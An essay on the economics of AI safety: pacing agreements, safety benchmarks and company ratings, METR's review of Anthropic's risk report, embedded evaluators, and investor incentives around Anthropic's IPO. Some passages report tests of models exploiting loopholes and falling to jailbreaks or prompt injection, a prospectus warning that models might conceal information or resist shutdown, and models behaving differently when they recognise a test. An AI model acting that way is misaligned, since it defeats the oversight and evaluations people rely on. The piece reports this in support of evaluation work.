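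Slowing capability research might even raise revenue for a while. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which capability research falls from 66% of a developer's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly $7 for each dollar it spent on compute to serve paying customers. It would have to cut prices to sell so much more, so each additional dollar would earn less, but it could lose a good part of that margin and still profit. Fear that rivals would soon have better models keeps a developer from doing this alone. If all of them slowed together, none would fall behind the others.

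Such an agreement would need a definition of capability research that companies couldn't evade by relabelling their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capability research, roughly as Anthropic did in its July estimate. Much research that serves both safety and capabilities would then count as capability research, and an agreement could discourage the work that customers are most willing to fund. Dean and Larsen would have companies log every job on their chips, and think that strict auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error would be larger than the entire share of compute that Anthropic used for safety research in the week it measured.

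## Ratings and audits of AI developers

Customers can reward the safer developer only if someone they trust tells them which one is safer. Car buyers can check ratings from NHTSA, IIHS or Euro NCAP. Outsiders have tried to assess AI developers by testing their models, grading the companies, and reviewing the developers' own safety arguments.

### Testing the model

The closest thing to a crash test for AI is AILuminate, which the nonprofit consortium MLCommons released in December 2024. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) quotes MLCommons founder Peter Mattson, who compares AI with cars and complains that companies were building AI into their products without a standard way to evaluate its safety.

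MLCommons' official test gives a chat model 12,000 prompts, one at a time. The prompts cover twelve kinds of hazard, from self-harm and defamation to chemical and biological weapons. Other AI models judge which answers break a written standard, for example by helping with a crime or calling a dangerous activity safe. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the share of such answers determines a grade for each hazard and one overall, on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons gives developers another 12,000 prompts for practice but keeps the official ones private so that nobody can train a model on them.

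MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that the benchmark grades a model by comparing its number of bad answers with those of several small reference models that anyone can download. A good grade therefore means that a model looks about as safe as others already available, or safer. If every model had the same dangerous weakness, all of them could still earn good grades.

A test of this size also can't detect rare failures. A model that answered all 12,000 prompts properly might still fail on one in 4,000 similar prompts, which for a popular chatbot would mean many bad answers a day. MLCommons acknowledges that it uses artificial prompts and doesn't test long exchanges. Nor would the test cover someone who prepared an attack over several innocent-looking conversations.

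Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that several frontier models earned Good or Very Good on AILuminate in normal use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreak prompts. IIHS found a similar drop in performance when it crashed cars on the passenger's side. MLCommons has drafted a separate jailbreak benchmark that measures how far a model's safety falls under attack.

MLCommons depends on funding from its members, which include large AI companies. It therefore has less incentive to publish bad results than IIHS, which is funded by insurers that lose money when people are hurt in crashes.

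Gray Swan, an AI-safety startup, launched a more specific comparison in December 2026. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks, mostly of models working as agents, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports large differences between the models. In 25 scenarios that tempted models to exploit a loophole instead of doing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. But the two models that best resisted prompt injection were also Google's, so a buyer who relied on the developer's name could easily have chosen badly.

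Even the best results leave a business exposed. Attackers who had 15 tries at Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 2.3% of cases. If 100 attackers each had 15 tries and their chances of success were independent, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one would succeed.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests and controls the findings. It isn't fully independent, because it has developed new benchmarks with Nvidia and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. But Nvidia's models did badly in the tracker, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

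### Safety scores and general ability

Some safety tests may mostly measure general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with the single factor that explained most of the differences in their scores on ordinary capability tests. Many of the safety scores rose closely with that factor. For example, a model that knows more facts will usually do better on a test of truthfulness, even if nobody has tried to make it more honest. A developer could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. On tests of dangerous knowledge, however, more capable models scored as less safe, because they also know more about subjects such as pathogens.

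If a safety score mostly tracks capability, customers who want the most capable model will raise the score without paying anything extra for safety, and the higher score will be poor evidence that the world is safer.

Testers have since produced some measures that are harder to confuse with general ability. MLCommons's draft jailbreak benchmark compares a model under attack with the same model in normal use, which removes part of the advantage more capable models have. Gray Swan's results also vary too much between hazards for a single factor to explain them easily. Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which training to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. Repeating the 2024 analysis on the newer tests would show how much of the problem remains.

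### Grading the company

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index tries to grade AI developers on things that no test of a chat model can show, such as whether they would delay a dangerous release or have a plan for controlling a more capable system. The July edition covers nine developers.

Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it came from the companies' own publications, along with news reports, benchmark results and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best.

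Anthropic's grade for existential safety, for example, is based on four indicators: the company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of models used internally, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator and assigns a single letter grade. The institute converts the letters to numbers and averages them. It keeps individual grades confidential, but if three reviewers had given D (1.0), D+ (1.3) and C− (1.7), the average would have been 1.33, or a D+, which is the grade Anthropic received.

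The overall score is the average of the six domains:

| Domain | Anthropic's grade | Value of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | B− | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

These values average 2.55, below the published 2.66, probably because the institute averages the exact domain scores, which the letter grades round down. The final grade is a C+ because a B− starts at 2.7. The 2.66 was the highest score in the Index, ahead of OpenAI's 2.28 and Google DeepMind's 2.01. The companies that failed were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

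Little of Anthropic's lead comes from existential safety, the domain closest to catastrophic risk, where it scored only slightly higher than OpenAI and both received a D+. The domain makes up a sixth of the total score. If Anthropic had scored zero in it, its overall score would have fallen by less than 0.3, and it would still have ranked first with a C+. Unlike Euro NCAP, which gives five stars only to cars with a minimum pedestrian score, the Index sets no minimum for any domain.

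One of the Index's reviewers made a related complaint, that companies were "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when they barely differed on the largest risks. A bank could reasonably use the Index to find a supplier that publishes more and protects whistleblowers better, but it would learn much less about which supplier is more likely to prevent a disaster.

The graders also can't verify what companies tell them, and the institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful. They may now have less information to work from. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much developers disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), though a change in the criteria may explain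 part of the drop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in the middle of that ranking.

The institute depends on donations rather than money from the companies it grades, but it isn't neutral about AI policy. In February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. One of the Index's indicators gives companies credit for answering the institute's questionnaire, and another for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence that the institute lists among its own projects. Both are in a domain with ten indicators, so they probably have little effect on the overall grade, but a company that objected to its grade could still cite them as evidence of bias.

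### Reviewing a developer's own case

A reviewer with private information can take on the harder task of judging whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions. METR did this in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, finished in spring 2026.

In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, automating research and development. A model able to do research by itself could speed up AI progress, or work on weapons, faster than people could respond. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer rule out that it had this ability. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and the most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an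 entry-level researcher within three months.

METR thought the survey was weak evidence. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as sixteen who thought it was one in a thousand. The survey's title and wording also hinted at the answer Anthropic expected. METR added that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. In its own trial the year before, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

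Five employees had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received but warned that following up only with the people who gave alarming answers could bias the result.

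METR also found gaps in Anthropic's reasoning. Showing that full automation of research was unlikely did not rule out the danger, because AI might speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before riskier work in fields such as biology. METR found this plausible but thought it needed an argument.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. This was a sensible way to judge Opus 4.6, but evidence from use exists only after release, which is too late if the model turns out to be dangerous.

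Anthropic's reply, as far as METR recorded it, dealt with the smaller points. The company sent extra material, some of it useful to METR, such as examples of the model's mistakes. METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the employee who had not answered and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. METR then published a second version of its review without those two criticisms, but still found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish the company's conclusion.

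The terms of the review favoured Anthropic, because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic allowed publication and removed nothing, even though the review found its evidence inadequate. This makes both organisations more credible. METR says it relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. But a developer determined to mislead METR could probably have done so, because METR had to rely largely on what Anthropic chose to show.

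METR reviewed only one section of Anthropic's report, and not the chapters on biological and chemical weapons. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, because it had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate Claude's answers. The Next Web reported the lapse under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but it also said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed.

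| | AILuminate | AI Safety Index | METR's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A model's answers | A company's practices | A developer's argument about one risk |
| Evidence | 12,000 private prompts | Mostly public documents, plus a questionnaire | The published report and private material |
| Assessor | MLCommons, using AI judges | Seven outside experts | METR's staff |
| Main source of money | The consortium's members | The institute's donors | METR's donors |
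| Result | A five-point grade | A letter grade | A written opinion |

### Why AI is harder to rate than cars

Crash ratings became trustworthy because testers could repeat the tests, check the results against real crashes, publish bad scores and make the tests harder. Organizations that rate AI have started to do some of this. MLCommons uses private prompts and has a harder test in draft, and the Future of Life Institute has publicly given three companies failing grades.

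Results are harder to repeat. MLCommons warns that its grades are uncertain because the AI judges make mistakes and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A panel's grades also depend on who is on it. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in the July Index, though part of the institute's text still lists its grade as a C+. OpenAI missed the higher grade by 0.02 points, and one of the seven reviewers was new.

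Checking ratings of AI developers' catastrophic risk against real catastrophes is close to impossible, because there would be too few of them. Kahane needed 154 deaths to check a single crash-test measurement. Suppose that ten badly rated developers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and ten well-rated ones each had half that chance. Together, the twenty would cause an average of one catastrophe about every 67 years, and a single catastrophe wouldn't show whether the ratings were right.

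Raters could check their ratings against small failures rather than catastrophes. If models that cheat often in Gray Swan's tests also break rules more often in real work, the tests help predict how models behave in use. Developers already have much of the data. Anthropic, for example, screens its own agents' decisions and counts the ones it blocks. If several developers published such counts in the same form, outsiders could start to check the ratings within months. They would still have to assume that a model prone to small failures is also more likely to cause a large one.

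Ratings of AI also go out of date quickly. METR finished its review of Opus 4.6 in late April, but the review did not apply to Mythos, a more capable model that Anthropic already had. In early December, the Future of Life Institute's website still listed the July Index as its latest. The Index's evidence predates the release of Fable 5, and Anthropic was by December selling Fable 5.2. Company practices change more slowly than models, but sometimes only slightly. One reviewer complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit", and four months after the Index's cutoff for evidence, METR's staff were working inside the company.

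A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus. Similarly, Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI model might do it without anyone at the developer intending it. No grade based on tests alone can fully rule this out, which is a good reason to let evaluators see how a company trains and monitors its models.

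### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested the finished model shortly before release. But a dangerous model could do harm earlier, while only the company's staff are using it, and the risk depends heavily on whether the company monitors its models and acts on warnings. Apollo says that testing finished models could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound. The Index's reviewers had also noticed that outsiders finished testing OpenAI's models only after a period of broad internal use.

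Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR's staff access much like an employee's. Six of them have company computers and office space, and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings. It can still require narrow redactions, but METR may object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

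These terms are much better than those of the spring, and they were hard to get. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared losing trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, but the details a rival would most want can also be the ones that show how dangerous a model is.

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it needs the company's approval to publish. For now, the risk most likely to harm large numbers of strangers therefore has a less independent reviewer than the risk of automated research. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

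OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but wrote that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

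Both developers choose their own evaluators, and either could presumably replace one that proved too critical. Companies also choose their financial auditors, and Enron's auditor approved the energy company's accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate, which would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Having someone else choose and pay the evaluator would be a stronger safeguard.

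### Laws and the White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 does not do this. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, each company commits to putting internal controls on its models, setting up a team to oversee them, having an outside party assess these practices, and appointing an independent board committee to receive the findings of both the team and the outside party. The commitments are voluntary and add little to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised. They may change the other signatories more, some of which had promised less.

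Under the accord, the companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. Common standards would help a careful developer because its rivals would then have similar costs. But rivals that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, and a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. The Center for AI Safety thinks the accord might protect such meetings, which could make them the most important part of the accord.

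The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law, and some American states have already passed laws. The Future of Life Institute's July report lists Illinois's audit law (SB 315), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as in force or due to take effect. The California law, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any.

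A law requiring audits would cover developers that don't care about their reputation for safety, just as Europe's pedestrian rules covered carmakers that didn't care about star ratings. It would do little good, however, if the developer could choose a lenient auditor, limit what the auditor saw and keep the findings private. The terms METR and Anthropic negotiated in October are therefore a useful model for legislators, as is the public funding of NHTSA's crash tests. Legislators would also have to specify what happens after a bad audit, because nothing obliged Anthropic to act when METR said publicly that the company's evidence was inadequate.

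### Whether anyone buys by the ratings

The makers of these ratings want buyers to use them. MLCommons designed its grades for companies choosing AI products, and Kolter says the tracker can help businesses that plan to run a free model on their own computers. Exame suggests that buyers use the transparency index to decide what to ask a supplier, such as how it stores a law firm's documents. These examples don't show that any customer has chosen one developer over another because of a rating. Salesforce's customers told the company that Claude was more secure, and independent benchmark results supported this, but the customers could have reached that view without reading the benchmarks.

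The Index's top three developers rank in the same order as in Menlo Ventures' 2025 estimate of the business market. This is weak evidence, because the three also sell some of the most capable models, which is reason enough to buy from them. The Index is also a poor guide for choosing a particular product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any one model performs.

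Researchers could test how ratings affect sales with the method Duong and Scott used for cars. AILuminate grades many models separately, and some must fall just above or below the line between two grades. If the models just above the line sold noticeably better than equally capable ones just below it, buyers would be responding to the grade. The Index covers too few companies for this test.

Ratings might work even if few buyers read them, since carmakers redesigned many vehicles after the first small-overlap results. The Index has had less visible effect. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, though approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States may have influenced it more than the Index did. No company has scored above a C+ in the last two editions, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their promises to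 pause. xAI, which had a D in the previous edition, did not return the questionnaire this time and received an F. A carmaker can't avoid a crash test by refusing to cooperate, because the testers can buy the car.

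## What investors and insurers reward

Investors and insurers, as well as customers, could help pay for safety. Investors supply much of the money that developers spend, and they might accept lower profits now for a smaller chance of disaster later. Insurers might charge careless developers more than careful ones. Until November 2026, outsiders had little evidence of what investors wanted, because no company that earned most of its revenue from selling frontier models had a public share price.

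### What the listing price measured

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after selling 980 million shares to the public at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO). The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company's outstanding shares at about $1.27 trillion. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier IPO. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook said investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available.

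That figure exaggerates the demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more than they want. But demand was clearly strong, since about half of the institutions that applied got nothing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

Days before Anthropic's listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If investors were paying for Anthropic's reputation for safety, the declaration should have reduced demand for the shares, but it had no obvious effect. Many investors may have disagreed with it or ordered their shares before reading it.

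Financial news had a much larger effect. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, and at $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances later that month. When the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, they began discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. During this decline, Anthropic gave METR's evaluators much wider access to the company, which should have raised its value to anyone paying for safety.

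Investors' remaining doubts were also commercial. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that some questioned whether Anthropic could keep growing so fast and withstand cheaper open-source rivals. Anthropic had encouraged investors to think about growth. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* notes that the company effectively put its potential market at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of all work by the world's "knowledge workers" in 2025.

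One way to look for a safety premium is to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, whose reputation for caution is weaker. At its first closing price, Anthropic was worth about 19 times its annual revenue of $67 billion. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A source told Reuters that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and that the company expected $70 billion by the end of the year, figures The Paypers also reports. The valuation it sought is 25 times the lower figure and about 18 times the higher one. Anthropic's multiple falls between the two, so investors were not obviously paying extra for its safety record. The comparison is rough because the companies also differ in growth, costs and products.

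### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic disclosed the danger to prospective investors. Wang and Soni counted about 80 pages on risks among the 261 main pages of the September draft prospectus, compared with 48 describing the business. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had devoted about 38 pages to its own risks. Anthropic wrote that its models might conceal information or resist being shut down, and in the public version it said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase CBS News quotes.

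Anthropic's long list of dangers is weak evidence of how much it does about them, because disclosing a danger makes a company harder to sue for concealing it. The list does show that people will buy shares in a company that says its technology might end in disaster and its spending on prevention might not pay.

Anthropic had also told investors that it must divide limited funds among computing power, staff and safety. It now has enough money for several times as much catastrophic-risk research, but not the chips and researchers to do it. The Irish Times puts Anthropic's cash after the sale at about $230 billion, and its safety compute costs roughly $1.2 to $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of that. The first-day rise in the share price, which went to the buyers rather than the sellers, was worth about $13.9 billion on the 980 million shares, also far more than a year of safety compute.

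But Anthropic has also promised much of its future income to other companies. Much of the $500 billion in its compute deals is due whether or not it uses the chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. With such fixed costs, Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing, so a long delay is more dangerous for it than for a company that could cut its spending.

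Anthropic's plan for growth also depends on speed. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. He concluded that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. But five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced the November delay, which suggests that a prospectus is an imperfect guide to what a company's leaders will do.

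### Who can protect unprofitable research

Research that never earns money needs support from someone with power over the budget. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against other interests. This duty gives them some protection, because shareholders would find it hard to sue them for giving up profit, but it does little to make unwilling directors spend more. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, so someone harmed by a model who owns no shares could not bring such a suit.

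Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the duty could lead some investors to value the stock less highly. An investor who buys only at a discount accepts safety spending, but the existing owners pay for it through the lower share price.

The founders' votes protect the research more firmly. Anthropic has five classes of shares:

| Class | Holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
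| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly large corporate partners | Normally none |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a single share | 50.1% on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through a single share | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees | Special matters only |

Ordinary shareholders therefore can't reverse a delay, however many object. The Los Angeles Times reports that the founders keep their majority until about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three. Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17* describes an exception for electing the Trust's directors.

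The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body run by experts in AI safety and public policy. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, writes that directors it appointed became a majority of the board in April 2026, but he answers "Kinda" when asking whether the Trust really elects the majority. Thezvi writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The Trust will matter more once enough founders have left.

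These arrangements let the founders do what they want regardless of shareholders' wishes, and at present they want to fund some expensive safety work. But Dario Amodei was also in charge when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. If he and the other founders decided to cut catastrophic-risk research, shareholders who valued it could not stop them.

For the same reason, Anthropic's safety spending doesn't show that its investors want it. At the listing, seven corporate partners agreed to buy $26 billion of nonvoting Class N shares at $83, the same price the public paid for voting shares. The partners had no reason to insist on a lower price, because votes that can't win are worth little and their shares gain votes when sold. Some of these partners also profit when Anthropic buys more computing power. Google, for example, is a large shareholder, and Anthropic owes it more than $100 billion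 for cloud computing. Google would lose from a disaster, but it earns money directly when Anthropic grows faster.

Investors who demanded safety, unlike those who merely couldn't stop it, might make their money conditional on a minimum safety budget or sell when the company weakened a safeguard. If most Class A holders voted for more catastrophic-risk research, that would also be good evidence of demand, even if the founders outvoted them. Before the listing, Anthropic told potential shareholders not to see their investment in "purely transactional terms", which may have put off some who would object to such research. It had enough orders for its shares without them.

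Investors may still end up paying for a lot of safety work without asking for any. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity. The Paypers values their combined stake at roughly $150 billion at the offer price, so the pledge is worth about $120 billion. If 5% of that went to catastrophic-risk research, that would provide $6 billion, several times the company's annual spending on safety compute. The founders have yet to give most of the pledged shares, and the shares could fall sharply in value. Research groups expecting the money might also become reluctant to criticise Anthropic.

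### The share price after the training delay

Anthropic announced its six-week training delay on Monday, 30 November, the seventh day its shares had traded. The shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is consistent with investors rewarding caution but doesn't establish that they do.

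The whole market rose that day, though by much less. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) gives a gain of 1.45% for the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies. One can allow for this as the airline studies did:

*unexplained rise = actual rise − β × rise in the market*

Here *β* (beta) measures how strongly the share price usually responds to the market. If Anthropic's share price usually moves twice as much as the index, its unexplained rise was 15.9 − 2 × 1.45 = 13.0%. Researchers normally estimate *β* from months of trading, but Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks.

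The stock had also risen by 10.98% on the previous trading day, a Friday, when there was no news of a delay. The Nasdaq rose by 2.31% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026), so with the same *β* the unexplained rise was 6.4%. Before that, the shares had fallen by about 15% in four trading days, to just below the offer price. The price was so volatile that it is hard to attribute a large movement on any one day to a single piece of news.

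The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* describes 30 November as part of a general recovery in AI shares after a sell-off. Several technology companies gained far more than the index. Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose by 7.35% after a bank praised its latest model. The data-storage companies Seagate and Western Digital and the security company Palo Alto Networks each rose by more than 10%.

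Investors may also have chosen Anthropic in particular because its technology seemed so powerful. Nolan reports weekend rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them, and some experts thought them exaggerated or mistaken, but some investors may have believed them. The delay itself could also have made the technology seem powerful, as Anthropic's refusal to release Mythos probably did in April.

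The gain was also so large that the delay is unlikely to explain all of it. Anthropic had about 13 billion shares, so a rise of $14.57 added roughly $190 billion to its value, nearly three times its annual revenue. Six extra weeks of safety work would be worth that much to shareholders only if they thought the company was in serious danger without it. The timing also casts some doubt on this explanation. Nolan reports a rise of about 7% at the opening of trading, so more than half of the day's gain came later, although investors may have needed time to digest an essay of over 4,000 words.

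The share price shows that investors didn't treat the delay as a calamity, but it can't rule out a modest penalty. If the recovery and the rumours would have raised the shares by 20% on their own, the delay cost shareholders about 3.5% of the company's value. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models.

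Averaging over more delays would give a better estimate, because unrelated news tends to cancel out. Suppose that such news typically moves Anthropic's shares by 6% a day, and that a safety delay raises them by 2%. The error in the average of *n* delays is about 6% ÷ √*n*. It takes 36 delays to reduce this to 1%, half the size of the effect, which is roughly where researchers would begin to trust the result. Fewer would be enough if trading were calmer or the effect larger, but one delay in the first fortnight of trading can't show whether investors reward safety.

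### Disasters that leave shareholders alive

Whether investors have a reason to fund safety depends largely on whether anyone would be left to own shares afterwards. In a disaster that left the economy working, lawsuits, bans and lost customers could destroy much of a developer's value. Suppose an accident would halve the value of a developer worth $1.3 trillion. Reducing the chance of the accident by one percentage point is then worth

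*1% × 50% × $1.3 trillion = $6.5 billion*

to its shareholders. They should gladly pay for a year of safety compute that achieved this, even if no customer noticed.

A careful developer can also be hurt by another company's accident. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its own business. Its shareholders, like those of airlines, therefore have a reason to support common standards and shared safety research.

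Many pension funds and index funds own a slice of nearly every company, so they also bear the losses that a disaster at one company causes at others. Economists sometimes call them universal owners. Suppose a disaster would wipe out the same developer and take 10% off the value of all other companies, together worth $60 trillion. The developer could reduce the chance of this by 1 in 1,000 at a cost of $3 billion. Its own shares would gain $1.3 billion in expected value, so an investor who owned nothing else would oppose the spending. But the other companies would gain an expected $6 billion. A fund that owned 1% of everything would bear $30 million of the cost and gain an expected $73 million.

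Universal owners also care less about which developer wins. A shareholder with all their money in Anthropic loses if a delay lets a rival overtake it, but a fund that owns both companies keeps much of the value. This protection is incomplete for now because OpenAI has no public shares, though it may list as early as 2027.

These funds would still face their own free-rider problem, since each gains from the others' campaigns for safety. At Anthropic, they could not outvote the founders. They also lack information about harm outside the company. Chakravorti argues that AI needs a second prospectus. If it described the risks to the public, it would be useful to universal owners, who own shares in the other companies that a disaster would damage.

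Even perfectly organised universal owners would protect wealth rather than lives. A disaster that killed a million people in a poor country might hardly affect global share prices. These owners would also profit when other companies they own used cheap, powerful AI, which gives them a reason to oppose long delays in AI development.

Limited liability weakens the incentive further. Shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay a company's remaining debts, so someone who bought a share at $83 can't lose more than $83. Suppose that a project has a 99% chance of making the developer $100 billion richer and a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. For the world, the expected result is

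*99% × $100 billion − 1% × $20 trillion = −$101 billion.*

The developer's shareholders can lose only the $1.3 trillion that the company is worth. Their expected result is

*99% × $100 billion − 1% × $1.3 trillion = +$86 billion.*

Investors who own shares only in the company running the project should want it to go ahead. Universal owners, who hold shares across the whole market, would be more hesitant because they would also bear some of the damage to other companies.

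Lenders have more reason than shareholders to demand caution about such gambles, because they receive only the promised interest if the project succeeds and may lose most of their money if it bankrupts the company. They can also write conditions into a loan. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and its riskier debt yields about 8.5%. But with $230 billion in cash, the company can probably refuse conditions it dislikes.

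### Why extinction hardly affects a share price

Investors who fear an ordinary disaster at one company can sell its shares and move their money to something safer, but no investment is safer than another if everyone dies. Thezvi makes this point by comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, which would perform identically in that case.

Suppose a developer's share will be worth $110 in a year and a government bond $108, unless everyone has died, which has a 5% chance. The share's expected value is $104.50 and the bond's is $102.60, so the share is the better buy. The developer then slows down to do more safety research, which lowers the share's future value to $107 but cuts the chance of extinction to 1%.

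| | Share | Bond |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value before the slowdown | $104.50 | $102.60 |
| Expected value after the slowdown | $105.93 | $106.92 |

The slowdown has made shareholders better off on average, because they are more likely to live to receive their returns. But the bond is now the better buy, because its owner gets the same reduction in risk without paying for it. Investors will therefore sell the share, and its price will fall relative to the bond's, even though the slowdown benefits every investor.

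Extinction risk might affect the price of all assets, since people who doubt they have a future may save less. That would hardly help the careful developer, because the same fear would also affect its rivals' shares and government bonds. Before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* offered a mock risk factor in which a company said it could not guarantee that its products would not cause civilisation to collapse. An investor who believed such a warning could do very little about it by trading.

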